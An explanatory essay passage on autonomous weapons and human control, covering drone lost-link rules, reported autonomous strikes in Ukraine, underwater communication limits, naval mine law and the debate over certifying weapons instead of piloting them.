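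A decision to strike a fixed target usually stays valid longer. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone attacks Russian oil refineries, sometimes from more than 1,000 km away. One operator told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages before each mission, with satellite images and a minute-by-minute schedule. A refinery won't move or change use during the flight, so people can make most of the decision before launch. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, but an operator still steers most of the final approach. Ukrainian officials wouldn't explain how the link works at that distance. Buildings can also change use over time, and a target list can be years out of date, as the school in Minab shows.

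### What the weapon does when contact ends

Every remotely piloted weapon needs a lost-link rule, which determines what the weapon does if it loses contact with its operator. The rule would apply, for example, if jamming cut off a drone as it neared a farmyard.

The drone could return to its launch point. This would spare the family in the farmhouse, but the drone would need enough battery for the journey and a way to navigate if jamming had also blocked its satellite positioning. It would also bring explosives back towards its own side. The drone could instead circle and wait for the link to recover, but a small drone can do this only briefly and is easy to shoot at while circling.

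To abort an attack, a weapon has to come down or explode somewhere harmless. The officer over Kosovo could see that the field he steered the weapon into was empty. If a drone loses contact over a village, nobody can find such a place for it, so it needs one that the operator chose in advance.

The drone could also continue to the truck if the pilot had already marked it, as drones with terminal guidance do, or it could look for another target. If the drone returns, waits or aborts, jamming stops the attack, at least for a time. If it continues, jamming achieves much less, which helps to explain why terminal guidance has spread in Ukraine. If it looks for another target, jamming turns a remotely piloted weapon into an autonomous one, and the enemy determines when and where human control ends.

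Attacks are still possible under the cautious rules, but they take more resources. CSIS reports that a target that once took eight or nine drones often takes only one or two with autonomous navigation. An army that insisted on a live link would need more drones and more of its pilots' time, and those pilots would often be within range of enemy fire.

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on lost links since 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to CNAS (2023). One clause covers semi-autonomous weapons, which should attack only what a person has selected, when they are mounted on unmanned vehicles. Designers had to ensure that if communications weakened or failed, such a weapon would not select and attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this clause, the farmyard drone could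 return, wait, abort or continue to the marked truck, but it could not look for another.

The clause allowed an operator to select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. If the operator selected a column of five trucks, the software could apparently choose among them after the link failed. The directive covered autonomous weapons separately, and this clause did not ban them.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the department's 2012 directive, sets out guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text still listed degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that the directive leaves unclear what counts as appropriate human judgement, especially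 under heavy jamming, and calls on the Pentagon to specify when people may be out of the loop. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Hindustan Times.

### Ukraine's tests near Bakhmut and in Crimea

Turning a drone with terminal guidance into an autonomous weapon may require little more than new software. The ZIR module, which CSIS also describes, already detects infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks, and locks on to them from 1 km away. Its maker is working towards a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own. The Fourth Law hopes pilots will eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map.

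Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, claims that his drones attacked people without human direction in a test. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that it took place in 2024, and Small Wars Journal places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of that year. By his account, ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator mode", used onboard software to search an area, and attacked what they found, with no link or video feed to an operator. He said that "everything it sees will be killed" (Niles, *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*). Piloted drones later found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck in the area.

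The only source for the claim is a man who makes drones for a living. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it, and officials at a news conference said that people make the final decision. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Ukraine bans its drones from fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, though officials had discussed relaxing the rules with defence companies. Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show how well the software chose its targets. The later flights showed some of what the drones had hit, but not what the rest had attacked, or whether they had ignored or struck any civilians.

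Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. One academic took the attack as evidence that keeping people involved is more effective, according to Tom's Hardware. That is possible, but the ban could also explain the lack of a second test.

Ukraine has since tried similar weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Censor.net's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The Times of London that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment there without killing any civilians. His account appears to contradict the ministry's statement in September that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike", unless the ministry was describing only the guided drones in ordinary use.

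### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators told The New York Times, in an investigation published on 24 August, that the drone had been choosing its own target.

According to Hindustan Times' account of that investigation, the small fixed-wing drone flew in with about five others, none of them transmitting radio signals. Operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. It struck the wall and exploded near people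 sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

The investigators based their conclusion on the drones' hardware and software. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, cautions that missing antennas would not by themselves prove autonomous targeting, because a drone can follow a programmed route to a fixed point. The wreckage also contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that sells from $249. Its contents were unencrypted, and specialists found images of the terrain for navigation and code that they said specified which kinds of object to recognise and attack. This code is much stronger evidence of autonomous targeting than the missing antennas.

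The evidence still has gaps. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of the fatal drone and similar ones, but the newspaper did not show the fatal one. Its reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. The technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed them. Bondar told the newspaper that, if the findings held up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

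The earlier capture of a Russian drone makes the account more plausible. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's forces, said that drone neither sent nor received signals and could find targets by itself. The Zaporizhzhia drone could probably choose its own target too, but it is less certain what target it had chosen when it hit the wall.

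The immediate cause of the deaths was a steering failure. A drone with terminal guidance, flying towards a tank that a pilot had marked, might have hit the same wall. A pilot with a working link might have flown round the building, or seen the people and turned away, though the attacks around Kherson show that some Russian pilots attacked civilians they could see. People also put the residents in danger by deciding to send explosive drones, which they had no way to call off, to a petrol station in a city.

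Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that holding anyone responsible would be difficult because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Once a drone is out of contact, only choices made before launch can count towards liability. He thinks courts are unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon kills in a way nobody foresaw, but acknowledges the opposing view that people who launch a weapon remain responsible for its effects. The Zaporizhzhia strike seems to fit that opposing view fairly well, since the operators chose the petrol station and could have foreseen that civilians would be nearby whichever object the software selected.

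Attacks by drones without a radio link may be harder to investigate than those in Kherson, where a UN commission could use the pilots' videos to establish what they had seen. A drone without a link would leave no video or operator's log. A drone with terminal guidance and one that chooses its own target can also have the same airframe, camera and computer, as Hindustan Times points out, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. Ukrainian companies already encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, according to CSIS. If Russian developers do the same, investigators may recover an intact drone and still be unable to tell whether a pilot marked the target.

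## Why can weapons under water rarely be piloted remotely?

Sea water blocks ordinary radio within a few metres and light within a few tens of metres. A longer wireless link has to use sound, which is too slow for steering and carries too little data for live video. Weapons under water therefore usually have no link to a pilot, even without the enemy jamming that breaks such links in Ukraine.

Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed submarine, armed with torpedoes, to wait in a strait that merchant ships also use and stop enemy submarines from passing through. An officer ashore would like to judge each vessel before the uncrewed submarine fires, much as a drone pilot can judge a truck in a farmyard.

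### Radio, light and sound in sea water

Dissolved salt makes sea water conduct electricity. A radio wave sets up electric currents in it, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. The distance over which the wave weakens to about 37% of its strength is called the skin depth. Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, put the conductivity of sea water at about 4 siemens per metre, which gives

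*skin depth in metres ≈ 250 ÷ √(frequency in hertz)*

At 100 megahertz, in the FM radio band, the skin depth is 2.5 cm. After 25 cm, the wave has less than one twenty-thousandth of its original strength. A more powerful transmitter hardly helps, because every further 2.5 cm removes 63% of the remaining strength.

Navies reach submerged submarines by using much lower frequencies. The skin depth is about 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz and 29 metres at 76 hertz. The US Navy used 76 hertz from 1989 to 2004 to send short coded messages to submarines. Waves of extremely low frequency can travel thousands of kilometres, but they do so above the sea and pass through water only at the end. Omeke and colleagues write that the waves can travel that far through sea water, which is impossible according to the formula. The transmitters needed aerials many kilometres long, so no submarine could carry one to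 reply. An officer might be able to use these frequencies to order the vehicle in the strait to stop, but could not receive a picture from it.

Light fades in a similar way. Ghazy, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Underwater Wireless Communication Systems and Networks*, model the loss as

*fraction of light remaining = e^(−c × distance)*

where *c* measures how much the water absorbs and scatters. With a typical value for clear ocean, 0.15 per metre, 5% of the light remains after 20 metres and about three ten-millionths after 100 metres. Coastal water is usually much murkier. *c* is lowest for blue-green light, but even that doesn't get far. *End-to-End Optical Propagation Modeling for Water-to-Air Channels* (2026) puts the usual limit at a few tens of metres in clear water.

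Sound travels much farther because water absorbs little of it, especially at low frequencies, but those frequencies also carry the least data. The table combines figures from these surveys, from Ramesh, Mann and Stumpf (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture*, and from *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024).

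| Link | Reach in sea water | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio | A few metres at most | High, but only at very short range |
| Very low frequency radio from shore | Tens to hundreds of metres below the surface | Short text messages, one way |
| Light | Typically 10–20 metres, about 100 in the best conditions | Up to a billion bits per second |
| High-frequency sound | Up to a few hundred metres | Up to hundreds of thousands of bits per second |
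| Medium-frequency sound | A few kilometres | Thousands of bits per second |
| Low-frequency sound | Up to about 20 km for data links | Tens to hundreds of bits per second, a few thousand at best |

### Steering and watching by sound

Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in sea water, so a signal takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km. If the vehicle reports a ship and the officer replies at once, the reply arrives more than 13 seconds after the report left. A ship at 30 knots moves about 200 metres in that time. In Thirtyacre's simulator, pilots had severe trouble controlling an aircraft with a delay of 1.5 seconds. Sound takes about that long to travel 1.1 km and back.

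The delay prevents an officer from steering the weapon by hand, but not from approving an attack. The target's identity doesn't change in 13 seconds, and a torpedo with its own sonar can correct for the distance the ship has moved. Getting enough information to the officer is harder. Modest compressed video needs about a million bits per second, so at 5,000 bits per second, one second of video would take over three minutes to send. Omeke and colleagues report that machine learning has compressed underwater data by up to ten times. Even if the already compressed video could be reduced by another factor of ten, each second of it would take 20 seconds to send.

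A better communications link wouldn't let an officer pilot a torpedo by camera, because the camera's range is limited by how far light travels through the water. At 40 knots, with 20 metres of visibility, a torpedo would have its target in view for about one second. The officer would have to rely on sonar instead. A short report of a vessel's direction, speed and probable type might be 200 bits, which would take two seconds to send at 100 bits per second. The officer could approve or reject an attack in time, but would see only the software's conclusion, without the evidence needed to check it independently.

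Sending the report can also reveal the vehicle, because sound spreads widely and an enemy submarine may detect the transmission before the officer has read it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this a paradox. Silence keeps an underwater weapon hidden and makes it harder to jam or take over, but it also prevents the navy from updating the weapon's orders, checking that it works or even knowing where it is. A navy may therefore choose not to communicate even when it could.

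Power also limits small devices left on the seabed. Omeke and colleagues give a typical battery capacity of 10 to 100 watt-hours for compact sensors, while a sound transmitter uses 10 to 100 watts. Continuous transmission would drain such a battery in six minutes to ten hours.

### What it costs to keep a person involved

A submarine crew can stay in contact with a torpedo through a thin wire or optical fibre. The cable unwinds from both the submarine and the torpedo, so neither has to drag it through the water. It carries sonar data to the crew and commands to the torpedo with almost no delay. A torpedo at 40 knots takes about eight minutes to cover 10 km, which gives the crew time to steer it away if they realise they have misidentified the target.

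A submarine crew guiding a torpedo by cable has to stay within the cable's length and avoid manoeuvres that might break it. They usually can't reload the tube until they cut the cable. If the cable breaks, the torpedo typically carries on with its own sonar, so it needs a rule for what to do when it loses its link, as an aerial drone does. This method also requires a crewed submarine nearby, although one of the main reasons for using uncrewed vehicles is to keep people out of danger.

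An operator on a ship can also control an underwater vehicle through a cable. Navies inspect and destroy mines this way, which is the clearest case of successful telepiloting under water. The mine stays still, so the vehicle can approach slowly until its camera gives a good view. A cable would be much less useful for following a submarine through a busy strait, because it can snag and it ties the vehicle to a ship that the enemy can see.

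An uncrewed submarine without a cable could surface to ask permission to attack. Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank* describes a vehicle that operates under water for days and surfaces to send data and receive new instructions. This suits a patrol better than an attack. If asking takes 20 minutes, a target moving at 15 knots will have travelled more than 9 km by the time the answer comes. García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025), in *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, found that some uncrewed underwater craft reach 15 knots, whereas crewed submarines typically reach 20 to 30, so the vehicle might never catch up.

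Instead of surfacing, the vehicle could send its messages by sound to a buoy, which would pass them on by radio. At 2 km, the sound would add less than three seconds to each round trip of communication. But the buoy would show the enemy where to look, and the enemy could jam its radio link. The navy could also keep the vehicle on the surface. DARPA designed a vessel called Sea Hunter to follow quiet submarines from above for months at a time. It gives up concealment, but people can reach it by radio.

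The last option is to use the vehicle as an autonomous weapon, for which the officer authorises a type of target, an area and a period before launch. It can stay silent and needs no one nearby, but the risk of attacking the wrong vessel depends on how many others pass. If each has a chance *p* of matching the target profile by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm among *n* vessels is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

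Suppose 20 merchant ships a day pass through the strait and each has a 0.5% chance of a false match.

| Authorised period | Merchant ships passing | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 10% |
| 10 days | 200 | 63% |
| 30 days | 600 | 95% |

These numbers are invented, and the risk is calculated as if each ship were a separate chance of error. The 30-day risk would fall to about 6% only if the software mistook no more than one ship in 10,000. It is often easier to shorten the period or choose an emptier area than to build software that accurate.

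Limiting the area also depends on accurate navigation. Satellite positioning doesn't work under water, and Ramesh and colleagues note that navigation from onboard motion sensors drifts over time. If the error were 1% of the distance travelled, a vehicle that had gone 300 km could be 3 km outside its authorised area without any sign of the error.

### Homing torpedoes and the CAPTOR mine

Navies have let underwater weapons partly select their own targets since the Second World War. In 1943 American aircraft began dropping a torpedo known as Fido near submarines that had just dived. It circled until it detected propeller noise, then steered towards the sound. Germany introduced a homing torpedo against convoy escorts the same year, and Allied ships responded by towing noisemakers to draw it away. German crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing, because the torpedo could home in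 on their own boat.

When a crew fires a homing torpedo at a ship they have identified, it works much like a drone with terminal guidance. Like the drone, it may switch targets if another vessel is louder or closer.

The American CAPTOR mine was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed. According to UNIDIR, it lay dormant until the sound of a passing vessel matched a stored signature, then launched the torpedo. Nobody took part in the decision at the moment of attack or updated the signatures after the mine was laid. It was an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and the US Navy introduced it in the late 1970s, long before the current debate about such weapons.

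UNIDIR asks whether the CAPTOR mine raised so little concern about human control because it could hardly move. Another possible reason is that there is no public record of one sinking a vessel in war. CAPTOR's long service shows that navies were willing to let a mine select its targets, but it doesn't show how well the mine would have done so in a busy strait.

### Rules for weapons that nobody can call back

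Lawyers began to deal with this problem before radio control was practical. Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking fishing boats and coastal trading ships after it ended. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegate estimated that the mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss. States that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If they stop watching the mines, they must warn of the danger as soon as military needs allow. Like the more cautious lost-link rules for drones, the convention requires a weapon to become safe when human control ends.

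The treaty has large gaps. It covers mines that explode on contact but not later ones that react to sound or magnetism. It forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a state can evade the ban by claiming any other purpose. As UNIDIR points out, it also sets no one-hour limit for anchored mines, and CAPTOR had no such limit either.

The San Remo Manual of 1994 fills some of these gaps. It isn't a treaty, but UNIDIR calls it an authoritative modern summary of the law by lawyers and naval experts. Its rules cover mines in general and require states to record where they lay them. States must also give notice when they arm mines, unless the mines can detonate only against vessels that are military objectives. A reliable CAPTOR would qualify for that exception, so a navy that trusted the mine's software could legally keep the minefield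 secret, and merchant crews would have no warning if the software mistook their ship for a military target.

Neither text settles what to call an uncrewed submarine that waits for weeks and then attacks. The label matters, UNIDIR explains, because a warship must search for shipwrecked people after an engagement and accept an enemy's surrender. A small vehicle could hardly rescue anyone, and its sensors might not recognise a surrender. If it is a weapon, those duties stay with the people who launched it, who may be too far away to carry them out. The one-hour rule is also a poor fit for a vehicle that can move under its own power for a month.

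### Is it easier to tell targets apart at sea?

Most of the ocean is empty, and very few civilians travel in submarines, so a weapon that attacks only large submerged vessels avoids most of the people it could wrongly kill. Engines and propellers also produce distinctive sounds, which UNIDIR says already allow navies to tell enemy warships from protected vessels on the high seas with a high degree of certainty. This is why the ICRC treats a submarine's sonar signature as a much safer target profile than a common make of truck.

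But a signature that identifies a machine doesn't show who owns it or how it is being used. Russia, China, India and several other countries have operated Kilo-class submarines, so recognising the class would not distinguish an enemy submarine from a neutral one. A merchant ship can become a lawful target if it carries troops, just as the farm truck did when it carried shells, but its engine will sound much the same with or without them. The US Navy's two hospital ships, which the law protects, are converted oil tankers.

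A vessel's acoustic signature also changes as parts wear out or crews replace them, and UNIDIR expects new uncrewed craft to multiply faster than navies can catalogue them. An enemy can also use decoys that play a submarine's sound, as Allied ships did with towed noisemakers in 1943. A person listening to the same sonar might also mistake the decoy for a submarine, so human review would help less than it does when a person can spot an inflatable truck on video.

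The waters navies most want to guard are often the busiest. About 90% of world trade travels by sea, and UNIDIR gives the Red Sea and the disputed waters around China as examples of crowded or contested areas. A state can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships to stay out. UNIDIR writes that under certain conditions this shifts responsibility for avoiding harm. Under the stricter San Remo Manual, declaring a zone doesn't free a state from its duties under the law of war.

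Longer missions make these problems worse. A refinery can remain a valid target for the length of a drone's flight, but an underwater vehicle may wait for weeks, and a ceasefire could begin in that time. If the vehicle doesn't receive the news, it may sink a submarine and restart the war. Its owners might still be able to recall it without a video link, because a long-range signal meaning "stop" needs only a few bits. But the vehicle would have to be in a position to receive the signal, and without a reply its owners couldn't be sure that it had.

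### Uncrewed submarines and North Korea's torpedoes

García García and colleagues identified 60 programmes to develop uncrewed military vessels in 17 countries between 2019 and 2024. Most of the recent programmes were for underwater craft, yet surface craft carried out nearly all of the 43 attacks the researchers could verify. Operators can control surface craft by radio, which probably explains part of this difference. The researchers note that designers generally give underwater vehicles more autonomy unless a cable connects them to an operator.

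The largest of these vehicles are the size of small submarines. Boeing advertises its Orca, which the US Navy has bought, as able to lay mines, hunt submarines and carry out strikes. These roles require different degrees of delegation. People can choose the site of a minefield in advance, so the vehicle only has to get there, although the mines may then select their own targets. A vehicle hunting a submarine without a communications link has to identify what it has found without human help. For 53% of the underwater craft they reviewed, García García and colleagues could not establish whether the craft carried weapons, so outsiders know little about how much navies plan to delegate to them.

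A fixed target is much simpler. If a submarine is tied up at a known berth, people can choose it before launch, and the drone needs to find the berth rather than recognise the submarine. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service said its underwater drones had hit a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, but Russia denied any damage.

North Korean state media announced in October 2026 that engineers had applied AI to the "target detection and the guidance function" of a torpedo called Zam-2.0, according to Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system*. On 10 November they announced a test of a new high-speed torpedo, due to enter service in early 2027. The Korea Times' *N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment* (2026) and The Straits Times' *North Korea test-fires new high-speed torpedo weapon system* (2026) attach the AI claim only to the October weapon,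 though press accounts sometimes conflate the two. It isn't clear whether the November torpedo uses AI or how the two are related.

Nobody outside North Korea has confirmed either claim. Fakti.bg's *North Korea Tests New High-Speed Torpedo* notes that state media published no photographs of the November test and no details of the torpedo's speed, range or guidance. The October wording could describe software that keeps a torpedo on course for a ship that the firing crew has chosen, which would refine what homing torpedoes have done since 1943. It could also describe a weapon that searches for and selects its own target.

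Analysts quoted by Yeni Şafak disagree about how much the technology would help. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University said AI could help a torpedo tell real targets from decoys. Yang Moo-jin, a former president of the University of North Korean Studies, said fast torpedoes are noisy and easy to detect, and North Korea doesn't yet seem able to make them quieter. The noise could also interfere with the torpedo's own sonar, giving its software poorer data for telling a warship from a decoy or a merchant ship.

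## Do teaming and telepiloting make autonomous weapons unnecessary?

Teaming and telepiloting make autonomous weapons unnecessary for many attacks, including one on a truck parked in a farmyard. They don't remove every use for such weapons, because a person can't judge each missile in a large salvo and can rarely judge a submarine that an uncrewed vehicle has found. The argument for doing without autonomous weapons altogether has three premises:

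1. A human decision makes a strike sounder, or morality requires one.
2. Human-machine teams keep most of the military advantage of automation.
3. People can usually stay in contact with a weapon, and when contact fails, a choice they made earlier can stand in for it.

If all three are true, no weapon needs to choose its own targets.

The parts of this argument come from different people. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, gave a strong version of the moral premise, which Heller quotes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heyns wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people, and that a human should decide afresh each time. Scharre supplied the military premise in his 2016 article on centaurs, calling the choice between humans and automation a false one.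 The idea that an earlier choice can replace contact is the principle behind terminal guidance.

Some well-known critics of autonomous weapons don't call for banning all of them. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban those that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, also says that not every autonomous weapon needs a ban, but that machines must never be allowed to target human beings, as Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports, citing the Guardian. Both positions could allow a weapon that targets missiles or submarines.

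### Must a person decide each time?

Heller, a professor of international law who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, replies to Heyns that machines carry out targeting rules people gave them and don't decide anything themselves. When an autonomous weapon kills, he argues, the people who chose which kinds of people and objects it would attack have made the decision to kill.

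This shows that people remain responsible, but it doesn't meet Heyns's condition, because a person decided only that trucks of a certain make were targets, not whether to strike this one, in a yard with a family in the house. Some strikes that people do approve may also fail the condition. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that it belonged to a man, was hardly making a fresh decision each time.

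Other moral objections are that a killer must suffer psychologically or risk their own life. Heller thinks people who make these objections overstate how much real soldiers do either, and rely on an outdated picture of war in which most killing is face to face. The objection about risk also applies to telepiloting, since a Reaper crew in Nevada is in no more danger than a programmer. Supporters of telepiloting can more easily object that machine killing reduces victims to data points, but this applies mainly to weapons that target people and has little force against those that intercept missiles.

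Heller's reply to the claim that humans make sounder decisions is more damaging. He writes that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and isn't angry or afraid, but decades of psychological research show that people don't match this ideal. He also argues that the law of war requires less understanding of people's intentions than critics assume. He concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do.

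The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes fit Heller's description of people. His forecast about machines is harder to assess, because error rates can't be calculated from the few reported attacks by autonomous weapons. He also compares the machine with the soldier alone, whereas the case for teaming compares the machine with a soldier and machine working together. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on that comparison. Teams usually did worse than their better member, but the results depended heavily on which member was better and how they divided the work.

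Heller's standard, compliance with the law, also leaves out mercy, which is why some people want a human to make the decision. He considers compassion irrelevant to compliance, and thinks that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good. But Scharre told the story of the girl scouting for enemy fighters because he believed the law would have allowed his team to shoot her. If Scharre was right, a robot that fired and soldiers who held back would meet Heller's standard equally well.

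The objection to autonomous weapons that Heller finds most persuasive is that democracies may go to war more readily if machines replace soldiers and fewer soldiers die. Weapons that also spared civilians would lower the barrier to war further. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Telepiloting has too, so this objection gives no reason to prefer a remote pilot to an autonomous weapon.

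### Certifying weapons instead of controlling them

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, shares Heller's doubts about human judgement but is less confident about machines. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she calls "meaningful human control" ill-defined. The term could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or watching a screen until impact with a chance to abort, a task people often do badly under pressure. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead and cites two disasters in support.

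On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The Black Hawks were carrying American, French, British and Turkish commanders and some Kurdish personnel. Someone on an American radar aircraft had given them permission to enter the zone, but hadn't told the colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15s. One investigation of the shootdown counted 130 human errors.

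In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process didn't catch the mistake.

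Cummings separates these cases by how uncertain the target was. The warehouse was fixed and known, and planners could have taken weeks over it. For such targets, she argues, the meaningful human decision is the final approval, and a pilot busy avoiding anti-aircraft missiles adds little. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit within metres of its aim point, and it is not subject to fatigue or fear. The helicopters were moving, and the pilots had little time. In 2019 she thought a person had to identify targets like these because computer vision was so unreliable. She showed an image-recognition program failing to recognise a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine when they lay at odd angles, as vehicles on a battlefield often do. But she wrote that if software ever proved better than people at this, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

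Certification would have two layers. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Engineers would then have to show, in rigorous tests, that the weapon identifies such targets and responds to unexpected events better than people would. The proposal would also end American arms manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

The Tomahawk is a weaker example than it looks, because people choose its target and so it isn't an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. Its record supports the idea that an earlier human choice can substitute for contact, but the strike on the school in Minab shows the limits of that idea. Tomahawks hit the school, and they went where people had sent them. Cummings writes that accountability is clear when people pick the wrong target, yet the United States still hasn't publicly accepted responsibility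 for that strike.

Testing is the harder part of her proposal. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a share *p* of the non-targets it meets. The chance that it passes *n* tests on non-targets without a mistake is

*(1 − p)^n*

Before certifying the weapon as better than people, testers would want any weapon that was no better to have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The person in the earlier worked example wrongly accepted 10% of non-targets, so 29 tests in a row without an error would be enough. The team with an independent reviewer wrongly accepted only 0.5%, so showing that a weapon was better than the team would take about 600. A weapon could therefore be certified as better than a lone, hurried pilot and still be worse than a well-run team.

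Even 600 tests without an error would show only how the machine performs in similar conditions. The inflatable trucks in the same example raised its false alarms sixfold overnight. Cummings accepts that engineers don't yet know how to predict when image-recognition software will fail. Her 2019 examples are old and the software has improved, but an enemy has had just as long to look for new ways to fool it.

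### When seconds decide

The claim that teams keep most of automation's advantage is weakest in missile defence. Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act. She says this is why systems such as Patriot and Israel's rocket-defence system, Iron Dome, have authority to launch by themselves.

Half a second is only the time needed to react, and judging takes longer. Suppose a missile flies 5 metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 20 metres up. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is within

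*distance in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height)*

with both heights in metres. That gives about 28 km. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in a little over 90 seconds, which is longer than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in about 30. If ten of the faster missiles come together, one officer has three seconds for each, and less in practice, because the ship's own missiles need time to fly out and meet them.

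No arrangement of screens solves this problem. More officers could share the work, but each would still have only seconds, and they would need to avoid firing at the same missile. People can decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode, which part of the sky it covers and which aircraft it must not attack. They can also watch it and stop it. But a weapon that fires on whatever enters that part of the sky selects its own targets, so it is autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

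A defender of the argument can narrow it to the claim that no *offensive* weapon needs to choose its own targets. The proposed bans that Cummings discusses are already limited to offensive weapons. Exempting defensive weapons is sensible because an incoming missile is military by nature and few civilians travel on its path. But defensive weapons can still be unsafe, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. Those batteries faced few missiles among thousands of friendly flights, so an automatic mode that crews switched on only for a salvo would have been easier to justify than one that stayed on.

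The bigger question is how far the argument from speed extends. A defender has to stop an incoming missile before it hits, but there is no such deadline for striking a truck parked in a farmyard. Other targets fall between these, such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives away within minutes. A person often has time to approve a strike on the launcher, but not to discuss it at length.

American planners expect deadlines to become shorter. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text says that the speed of future war and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also predicts that AI will start actions while people monitor them, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon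 official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If two armies each automate because the other might, and not because an incoming missile sets a fixed deadline, both will have less time to judge.

Besides adding speed, automation lets a few people use many weapons, and teams keep more of this advantage than critics might expect. In the earlier example, checking what 100 drones found, at 30 seconds per find, kept five people constantly busy. Ten people could do it with time to rest and to handle several finds at once. A force that required a human decision for every target would then need perhaps a dozen people for 100 drones, including a commander and someone to follow strikes to the end. Steering them all by hand would take 100 pilots. If each check took two minutes, the force would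 need 40 checkers, but its total would still be less than half the number of pilots, provided that the drones can send their pictures back.

### Jamming, water and the case for exceptions

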